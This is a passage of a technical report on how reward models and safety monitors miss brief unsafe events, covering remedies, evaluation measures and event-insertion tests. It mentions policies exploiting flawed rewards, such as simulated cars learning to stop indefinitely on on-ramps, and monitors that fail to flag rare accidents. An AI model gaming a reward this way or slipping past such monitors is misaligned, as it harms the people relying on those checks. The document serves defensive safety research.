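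To train a policy, they define the cost of a step as −log P̂, which turns the product into a sum, and limit the average total cost per run to −log 0.9, or 0.105. They cap each step's cost at 7 for numerical stability. This hardly weakens a brief event, since one step can still reduce the probability to less than a thousandth. The limit is meant to allow violations in 10% of runs, but if each violating run has a total cost of 7 and the others have none, it allows them in only 1.5%.

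The 12 test tasks involved simulated robots that ran under a speed limit, circled inside a boundary or ran down a corridor. The hidden rule allowed up to 25 bad steps per run. Policies trained with TraCeS stayed within this limit on average in all 12 tasks, both with the full set of labels and with only 1,000 labelled runs per task. A simpler baseline, which learns a score for how bad each step is and a threshold for the total, succeeded in 5 tasks with its full set of labels and in 2 with 1,000. But on some tasks TraCeS earned less reward than a standard method given the true scores, including 13% less for a four-legged robot and 21% less for a two-legged "cheetah".

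These results support learning step costs from coarse labels, but they are weak evidence for the product, because the baseline also adds up its step costs and lacks the recurrent memory. The tests also provide little evidence about brief events, because a violation occurred only at the 26th bad step of a run. The learned costs did peak near that step, so the method can locate a moment that no label identified.

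A small experiment used human labels for something closer to a brief event. A person watched 100 runs of the cheetah for each of three training repetitions and marked those in which it fell over. The resulting policies stayed upright in 20 of 30 test runs, compared with 15 for an earlier method and 10 for the baseline. Thirty runs are too few to show that the new method is better than the earlier one.

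The timing and accuracy of the labels also matter. When each of 5,000 runs had only one label, given at the end, two of four tasks exceeded the cost limit, one with an average cost of 51. When 5% of labels were wrong, the cost for a one-legged hopping robot rose from 18 to 34, while three other tasks stayed within the limit even when 10% were wrong.

### A smooth part and a sparse part

A developer can also split a single score into a smooth part m and a sparse part a, which is zero at most steps. If every step has a target y, the objective is

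$$\sum_t (m_t + a_t - y_t)^2 + \lambda \sum_t (m_{t+1} - m_t)^2 + \kappa \sum_t |a_t|$$

The first penalty applies only to the smooth part, so an event represented in the sparse part instead incurs a penalty of κ per unit of depth. *Continuous-Domain Formulation of Inverse Problems for Composite Sparse-Plus-Smooth Signals* (Debarre, Aziznejad and Unser, 2021) proves for a related problem that two penalties produce a signal of this form. *Signal Decomposition Using Masked Proximal Operators* (Meyers and Boyd, 2022) generalises the idea to any number of components, each with its own loss.

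In the 100-step example, setting the derivatives to zero shows that the sparse part becomes active only if the drop is deeper than

$$A_{\min} = \frac{\kappa / 2}{1 - 1/\sqrt{1 + 4\lambda}}$$

A deeper drop loses κ/2 of its depth, and a shallower one shrinks as it would under smoothing alone.

| λ | κ | Smallest one-step drop that counts as an event | Score left from −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 2.4 | −8 |
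| 10 | 10 | 5.9 | −5 |
| 10 | 20 | 11.8 | −1.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 9.0 | −5 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.3 | −5 |

When smoothing is strong, the cut-off is close to κ/2, so what counts as an event depends almost entirely on κ. λ matters more when it is small, because the smooth part can then follow much of the drop by itself.

A fixed penalty κ₀ for each non-zero step, whatever its size, would preserve a drop's full depth. With λ = 10 and κ₀ = 54, this holds for any one-step drop of more than 8. *Sparse and Smooth Signal Estimation* (2018) explains that the absolute value is more popular because counting non-zero entries makes the problem non-convex and hard to solve exactly. The paper therefore looks for convex approximations that come closer to the count than the absolute value does.

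Wrong labels can enter the sparse part as easily as real events. If the targets contain independent errors with a standard deviation of 3, as in earlier examples, the sparse part under the fixed penalty would include the unsafe step about 74% of the time, along with about one harmless step per run. An alarm on the unsmoothed scores would do about as well, so the split doesn't make a one-step event easier to detect. It does let a developer smooth the other steps without erasing the event, and it produces a short list of exceptions for a person to check. Allowing only negative values in the sparse part would remove about half of the false events and prevent spurious bonuses like the one for goblins.

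The split works best when events are rare and short. Mou and Shi (2022), in *Compressed Smooth Sparse Decomposition*, who look for small defects on smooth surfaces, prove that only one split is possible if

$$\mu < \frac{n}{2\,r\,s\,l}$$

where n is the number of points, r the number of basis functions that make up the smooth part, s the number of events and l the length of each. The number μ is at least 1 and grows if the smooth part can itself concentrate on a few points. For 100 steps and ten basis functions, the guarantee covers at most four one-step events, and not even one event of five steps.

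This work concerns signals and images in which every point is measured. A reward model could also have two outputs with different penalties, but comparisons would still leave the depth of a brief drop in reward uncertain. In the example with a single labelled pair, smoothing left a gap of 2.8 between the unsafe step and ordinary ones. Adding a sparse output, with a penalty of weight 1 on its mean absolute value, raises the gap to 5.3. If the weight exceeds about 11, the sparse output stays at zero and the gap remains 2.8.

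### Weaker smoothing where change is likely

A developer who knows when scores are likely to change can keep one output and relax its penalty at those moments:

$$\lambda \sum_t w_t\,(r_{t+1} - r_t)^2$$

The weight w is normally 1 but falls to 0 when, for example, a force sensor detects a contact or the robot moves to a new stage of the task. With step targets and λ = 10, removing the penalty on both sides of the unsafe step restores its score from −1.6 to −10. But if w falls to 0 one step late, the score is only −2.7, because the penalty still ties the unsafe step to the one before it. Relaxing the penalty for several steps around each contact would be safer.

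This approach depends on recognising the kinds of moments when harm can occur. A contact sensor, for example, does not help if the robot pours the wrong liquid. But the signal only has to indicate that the score might change, which is much easier than deciding whether something bad has happened. A false signal only leaves a few steps unsmoothed.

A robust penalty needs no such signal. It stops growing once a change exceeds some size T:

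$$\lambda \sum_t \min\big((r_{t+1} - r_t)^2,\; T^2\big)$$

With λ = 10 and T = 1, keeping a one-step drop adds 20 to the loss, 10 for the fall and 10 for the recovery. Smoothing it adds 0.84 times the square of its depth. Minimizing the loss therefore preserves drops deeper than about 4.9 in full and smooths shallower ones.

Training may not find that solution. If it starts from flat scores and moves in small steps, the unsafe step's score ends at −1.6, because lowering it slightly further raises the loss. If it starts from an unsmoothed fit, the score stays at −10. Meyers and Boyd similarly guarantee the best split only for convex losses, and describe their methods as good heuristics for nonconvex ones. A developer should therefore fit the labels first and add the robust penalty later, as Wang and colleagues did with an ordinary penalty in model-based learning.

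No published experiment appears to have tested relaxed penalties on brief unsafe events. The closest evidence is that the language-model probes did best when only the harmless conversations were smoothed. That method requires labels showing which training examples are harmless, but not where in a harmful example the score should change.

### Asking about hazards on purpose

None of these designs can detect a hazard that is missing from the labels. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with a method called ReQueST. It first learns a model of how the environment behaves, then generates imaginary trajectories and asks a person to label every step as good, neutral or unsafe. A one-step event therefore gets its own label without the agent having to cause an accident.

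Each query maximises one of four quantities, plus a term that favours realistic trajectories:

- disagreement between several reward models
- predicted reward, to find behaviour that the model overrates
- the negative of predicted reward, to collect more unsafe examples
- distance from the trajectories that already have labels

Smoothing could undermine the use of disagreement between reward models to choose questions. If the models all share a strong smoothness prior, they may give the same flat score at a hazard, so there would be no disagreement to prompt a question about it. Searching for novelty doesn't depend on the scores, so it could still reach the hazard.

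Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users who always gave the correct label. In a two-dimensional navigation task, the agent trained in one corner and then started in the opposite one, close to a trap. ReQueST's reward model detected all the unsafe states, and the agent never entered the trap. Methods that collected labels only for behaviour in the training environment detected none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

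The navigation result depended on allowing unrealistic queries. But in a car-racing game, queries that followed the learned dynamics worked best, partly because people could struggle to interpret unrealistic ones. ReQueST can therefore discover hazards that nobody listed, but only if the environment model can generate them in a form that people recognise.

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a person looks for the hazards instead. A world model, which is a learned simulator, is trained on recordings of past driving. A person then drives in the simulator for a few minutes and makes some mistakes on purpose. In the car-racing game, ten such drives took five minutes. On the same task, ReQueST needed more than three minutes to generate one 50-step clip, or about four hours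 for the 75 clips used for its best model.

The person next compares pairs of 20-step clips and marks whether each is safe. If only one clip is safe, the model trains towards a 100% preference for it. If both are safe and the person prefers one for another reason, such as speed, the target is 75%. Kazantzidis and colleagues explain that the higher target pushes the model harder during training. The target also affects depth directly, because under the Bradley–Terry model a 75% preference corresponds to a difference of 1.1 in summed reward, while a 100% preference sets no upper limit on the difference. Reward differences based on safety can therefore become much larger than those based on other preferences.

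After 500 comparisons, about an hour of work, a car that planned its route with this reward spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on plain preferences (p = 0.004, or 0.02 when labellers could also declare a tie). It slowed down in bends, while the others often kept going and briefly touched the grass or spun out. It scored lower on track coverage than the car trained on plain preferences with ties (p = 0.006). The safety question added less than a second to each comparison. These results come from ten test drives per method.

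The method tolerated many labelling mistakes about speed or style, but few about safety. The car still avoided the grass almost completely when 60% of the answers for pairs of safe clips were corrupted. When the errors affected pairs with an unsafe clip, performance held up fairly well to an error rate of 10% but broke down beyond 15%. Two people who labelled the same clips disagreed on only 2% of such pairs. That figure excludes pairs that either person skipped, often because the pair was ambiguous or the simulated images were faulty.

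Someone also has to name the hazards. In a harder version of the game with potholes and other cars, labellers chose the most serious reason for each preference, and the developers gave each reason its own target. Lowering the target for one hazard usually made the car less careful about that hazard and more careful about the others. But when Kazantzidis and colleagues gave collisions less weight, the car also hit more potholes, because collisions pushed it into them. The simulator also can't show hazards missing from its recordings, so Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest including past failures or staged ones, such as a robot dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain.

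### Matching the remedy to the failure

The table shows where each remedy makes an event visible. Two of the remedies come from earlier sections: comparing the moments before and after a loss of progress, and pooling scores by their maximum or over a short window.

| Remedy | At the step | In the return | To the monitor | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cost with a limit | yes, if labels narrow down the time | yes, the limit replaces the trade-off | yes, if the alarm uses the cost | labels for violations |
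| Product of step credits | yes, with checkpoint labels | yes, as a cost | yes, and the alarm stays on | false alarms in long runs |
| Smooth part plus sparse part | yes, above a chosen depth | partly, by restoring depth | yes, if the alarm uses the sparse part | wrong labels that look like events |
| Relaxed or robust penalty | yes, if it relaxes at the right moment | partly, by restoring depth | only with suitable pooling | a signal for likely changes, or careful training |
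| Labels for hazards | yes, where examples were missing | yes, where examples were missing | only with suitable pooling | people's time and a good simulator |
| Comparisons before and after a loss | yes, for losses that last | partly | only with suitable pooling | annotated setbacks |
| Maximum or short-window pooling | no | no | yes, if the step score drops | more false alarms |

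## How to test whether a reward model sees brief events

A test of a remedy for smoothing should show whether the remedy has failed. The usual scores for reward models do this poorly because they average over many steps or many pairs of runs, and a brief event makes up a tiny part of either.

### What average error leaves out

Suppose an unsafe step with a correct reward of −10 occurs once in 10,000 steps, and a reward model scores it 0. The squared error at that step is 100, which adds only 100/10,000 = 0.01 to the mean squared error. If the model's errors on the other steps have a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.26.

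Ranking accuracy hardly changes when a reward model misses a rare, brief event. If each run has 100 steps and the event occurs in 1% of runs, about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one run with the event. A model that misses the event ranks about half of those pairs wrong, which lowers its accuracy by about one percentage point. With 1,000 test pairs and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is 1.4 points, which is larger than that drop.

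Both figures describe the runs that the developer collected, but selection and training change how often each kind of run occurs. If the unsafe step is part of a rewarding shortcut, the unsafe runs may score highest. Picking the best of 100 runs then yields an unsafe one 63% of the time, and among the selected runs the ignored event adds 0.63 to the mean squared error instead of 0.01. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a traffic simulation in which a policy learned to exploit a flawed reward by making cars stop indefinitely on on-ramps. Human drivers hardly ever do that, so data on human driving would barely have tested how the reward scores it.

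Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove how bad this can get when a language model proposes responses and a reward model helps to choose one. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the language model's own responses. Let C be the coverage of some better policy, meaning how many times likelier that policy is to give its responses than the language model is, averaged over those responses. For any method of choosing, there is a true reward and a reward model with this error for which the method falls short of the better policy by at least

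$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

An error of 10 on one response in 10,000 gives ε² = 0.01. For a policy that always gives that one response, C is 10,000, so the shortfall is at least 2.5. The result holds for a single prompt when C is at least 16. It is a worst case, so a low average error guarantees little, but a typical reward model may do better than this.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to squared error because doubling every score changes the error but not which response wins. They count how often the reward model and the true reward disagree about which of two responses is better. Under this measure, picking the best of N responses is optimal for win rate if N is well chosen, although reward hacking remains a risk when N is large. But win rate counts a slightly worse response and a disastrous one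 as the same loss. Sriraman and Block show that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss of true reward, so their measure is poorly suited to rare accidents.

There is also a good argument that some errors on rare outputs don't matter. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove for a simplified policy that if the learned reward is wrong only on outputs with a small enough initial probability, training hardly differs from training on the true reward up to time T. The probability has to be below

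$$\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}$$

where ε is the largest difference between the two policies that the developer accepts, Δ is the largest reward error and B is the size of the output's features. With ε = 0.01 and Δ = B = 1, the guarantee lasts until T ≈ 0.5 for an output with a probability of one in 10,000, and until T ≈ 1 for one in a million. Making the event a hundred times rarer therefore less than doubles the guaranteed time. A developer who relies on this argument has to know how often the initial policy causes the event and limit how long training runs.

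### What EPIC averages over

Some measures compare a learned reward directly with the true one. The best known is EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, from Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. EPIC first removes potential shaping, which doesn't affect the best policy, from both rewards. It then computes their correlation ρ over a set of transitions, the coverage distribution, and converts it into a distance between 0 and 1:

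$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Suppose ordinary rewards have a variance of 1, and the learned reward matches the true reward except that it ignores the −10 event. The event adds 0.01 to the variance of the true reward, so ρ = 1/√1.01 = 0.995 and the distance is 0.05 (leaving out the shaping correction). Gleave and colleagues found similar distances for rewards that worked well. In a maze task, a reward learned from preferences was 0.069 from the true one, and policies trained on it did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward.

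Gleave and colleagues also built a reward, Mirage, to defeat such measures. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, which it rewards more than the goal. The next table shows how Mirage's distance from the true reward depends on the policy used to collect the transitions.

| Reward | Distance, random policy | Distance, expert policy | Distance, mixture of both | True return after training |
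|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.0001 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

With transitions from the random or the expert policy, Mirage looks better than the reward learned from preferences, because neither policy often visits the remote spot. The mixture visits it more often, so the error shows up. Mirage's error is a false bonus, but a missing penalty at a rarely visited state would go undetected in the same way. If the coverage distribution leaves a state out completely, the reward there has no effect on the distance.

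EPIC comes with a limit on how much true return a policy can lose:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{16\,K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\, D$$

Here K must be large enough that K times the coverage of any transition is at least the probability that an optimal policy makes that transition at any given time. If the unsafe step has a coverage of one in 10,000 and the optimal policy for the learned reward is certain to take it at a given time, K is at least 10,000. With K = 10,000, a reward size ‖R‖₂ of 1 and γ = 0.99, a distance of 0.05 guarantees only that the loss is below 800,000.

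*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani et al., 2023) criticises EPIC's guarantee and proposes a family of measures that bound the worst-case loss from above and below. Under this definition, a developer can compare rewards by the largest difference at any transition instead of an average. Such a measure would react strongly to the ignored event. But it requires the true reward at every transition, which is seldom available outside small simulations, and STARC measures also depend on how the environment behaves.

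Training a policy and watching it can also fail to reveal a flaw in the reward. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards on a small grid, one of which included a cliff with a penalty of −4. When every move succeeded, both rewards led to the same route. When the agent could slip, the best policy for the cliff reward incurred a penalty of −1 to stay further from the edge. A developer who tested only without slipping would not notice if smoothing had shrunk the cliff's penalty.

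### Inserting events into safe runs

An event-insertion test avoids these averages by creating the rare case on purpose:

1. Collect safe runs that the reward model has not trained on, and keep an untouched copy of each.
2. Put one event into the other copy. In a simulator, this can mean restoring a saved state, changing one action and letting the run continue. In a software agent's log, it can mean replacing a harmless command and its output with a destructive command and its output.
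3. Vary the event's duration from one step to about 25, its seriousness, and its position, including the last step of the run.
4. Have a person confirm that the event is visible in what the model receives, at the model's own frame rate and resolution.
5. Score both copies and compare them.

The copies differ only in the event and its consequences, so comparing them shows how the model responds to the event. The first measurement is the largest drop in step score during the event or just after it. People may not agree on how large the drop should be, but a developer can compare it with the drop the same event causes when it lasts 25 steps. With the squared-difference penalty at λ = 10, a one-step event would cause only 16% of that drop.

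A matched pair is a weak test of ranking, because a drop of 0.001 in reward is enough to put the unsafe run second. The developer should also compare the unsafe run with safe runs that complete less of the task, to find how much extra task reward cancels the penalty. In the shortcut example, the correct penalty outweighs any gain in task reward below 10, while the smoothed penalty outweighs only gains below 1.6.

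The alarm should use the same pooling as the monitor does in practice. Its threshold should come from a separate set of untouched runs, and each version of the reward model needs its own threshold because smoothing shrinks both the noise and the drop. A detection rate is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate. In the robot benchmark from Liang, Lin and colleagues, one version of the model LRM-8B caught 75% of decreases in progress, more than any other specialised model, but recognised only 17% of increases.

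The most useful summary is a plot of the smallest event the monitor detects at each duration. The table gives the values to expect when a squared-difference penalty smooths step scores whose noise is independent and has a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is set so that one harmless step in 10,000 sets off the alarm, and an event counts as detected if its middle step sets off the alarm 90% of the time.

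| Smoothing strength λ | Smallest depth detected, 1 step | 5 steps | 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 5.8 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 15.8 | 3.6 | 1.1 |

Counting an alarm at any step of the event as a detection would lower the figures for longer events, to 3.4 for five steps and 2.4 for 25 without smoothing. Under either rule, λ = 10 makes the monitor better at detecting long events and almost twice as bad at detecting one-step events. A single detection rate over a mixture of durations would hide this, and could rise or fall with λ depending on the mixture.

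### Separating smoothing from missing examples

A miss at the usual λ doesn't show that smoothing caused it. The developer has to train the model again with the smoothness term removed and at several values of λ, with the same data and several random seeds each time. Repeating this with some examples of the event added to the training data makes the causes easier to tell apart:

| λ = 0, no examples | λ = 0, with examples | Usual λ, with examples | Likely cause of the misses |
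|---|---|---|---|
| missed | detected | detected | too few examples |
| either | detected | missed | the smoothness term |
| missed | missed | missed | the input, the representation or the labels |

Setting λ to zero removes only one source of smoothness. The labels, the encoder and any moving average can each still hide the event, so a developer should change them one at a time where possible and look at the raw step scores before any pooling.

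Both versions of the model should score the same events, because the comparison then needs fewer of them. Only events that one version detects and the other misses provide evidence about which is better. Suppose the unsmoothed model alone detects 12 events and the smoothed model alone detects 2. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time.

### How many events are enough

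If a reward model misses none of 300 independent events, its miss rate for events like those tested is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. A model that misses a fraction p of events has a (1 − p)³⁰⁰ chance of missing none of the 300, and this chance is 5% when p = 0.99%. With no misses, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of events, so showing a miss rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 events. One miss in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and showing a rate below 1% then takes about 475 events in total, with no second miss.

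The events have to be independent. If a developer inserts 30 events into each of ten recordings, and the model tends to catch all or none of the events in a recording, the test provides little more information than ten independent events would. With no misses in ten events, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. The limit also applies separately to each combination of duration and depth, so testing five durations at five depths with 300 events each takes 7,500 events. That is practical if a program inserts them, but not if people stage them.

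The same rule applies to false alarms, where it is often the tighter constraint. No alarms in 300 untouched runs puts the false-alarm rate below about 1% per run. If real events occur in one run in 10,000, a monitor that detects 99% of them and has a 1% false-alarm rate raises about 100 false alarms for each real event it detects.

### Scoring rules that flatter a detector

In time-series anomaly detection, the scoring rule can matter more than the detector. For years, many researchers used point adjustment, which counts a whole anomalous interval as detected if the detector flags any point in it. They reasoned that one alert may be enough for a person to react in time. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives an example in which this adjustment raises the F1 score from 0.32 to 0.85 without changing the detector.

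*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) showed that point adjustment, which counts a whole anomaly as detected if any step in it is flagged, can make even random scores look state of the art. Suppose a detector flags 1% of steps at random in a recording of 10,000 steps with one 300-step anomaly. It has a 95% chance of hitting the anomaly. If it does, it gets credit for all 300 steps, against about 97 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.86. The same detector has only a 1% chance of hitting a one-step event, so a high adjusted score on long events doesn't show that a detector can find brief ones.

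Scoring every step separately also gives long events more weight, because they contribute more steps. *DQE* (2026) points out that under most measures, a detector that finds one event can score higher than one that finds them all. If a test set contains one 100-step event and ten one-step events, a detector that finds only the long one has a recall of 91% by steps but 9% by events. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes a compromise that combines recall by events with precision by steps. Safety tests should still report recall by events separately for each duration.

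Some measures also accept an alarm close to the event. A tolerance of five steps on either side turns a one-step event into an 11-step target and raises the random detector's chance of hitting it from 1% to 10%. The tolerance should match how much delay the user can accept. No delay is acceptable if the monitor has to block a command, but a long one may be fine for someone who reviews recordings the next day. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) notes that most measures account poorly for delay, so it is best to report the delay itself.

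Choosing the best of many results inflates scores too. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested the measures that replaced point adjustment on 250 time series with one anomaly each. Lyu counted how often a detector without any skill reached at least 90% of the score of the best of six real detectors:

| Measure | One random attempt | Best of 41 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 98% |
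| Area under the ROC curve | 4% | 60% |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 2% | 8% |

With a single anomaly, the area under the ROC curve for random scores varies widely around 0.5, so the best of many attempts can score high by chance. The area under the precision–recall curve for random scores is close to the share of anomalous points, typically 0.34% in these series, and is unlikely to rise much by chance. A developer who trains eight versions with different λ and five seeds each has 40 chances to get a high score by luck. The developer can avoid this problem by choosing λ, the seed and the threshold on one set of events and reporting the result on another.

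### Artificial events can be too easy or too hard

A reward model can pass an insertion test by detecting traces of the editing rather than the event itself. A spliced video may jump in brightness, and a destructive command that a developer pastes into a log may differ in style from the agent's own commands. Liang, Lin and colleagues warn that reward models trained on synthetic failures can learn these editing artefacts instead of the failure.

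Sham events help to show whether a model is responding to an inserted event or to the edit that inserted it. The developer makes the same kind of edit with harmless content, for example by replacing one safe command with another, or by cutting a video and rejoining it without adding an accident. If the model flags 95% of inserted accidents and 2% of shams, it is probably responding to the accidents. If it flags 60% of the shams, much of its apparent skill comes from detecting the edit. Test events should also come from a different process than any events in the training data.

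Real accidents can also be easier to detect than inserted ones, because many build up gradually. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor that predicts safety violations from an agent's estimates of future reward. In three standard tasks, it could predict violations about halfway through a run. If a developer inserts an accident without any build-up, such a monitor would have no warning signs to detect, so the test would understate its value for accidents that do have them.

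Even a few real events are worth keeping for a final check. If a model catches all 300 artificial events but misses 6 of 30 real ones, its miss rate on real events is probably between 8% and 39%. The 1% upper limit on the miss rate applies only to the artificial events.

Inserted events also cover only the hazards someone thought of. To look for others, a developer can generate 10,000 new runs with the current policy and ask people to watch the 100 that the reward model scores highest and 100 chosen at random. If unsafe steps appear in ten of the highest-scoring runs but only one of the random runs, the reward model is probably failing to penalise something that the policy would learn to do more often.
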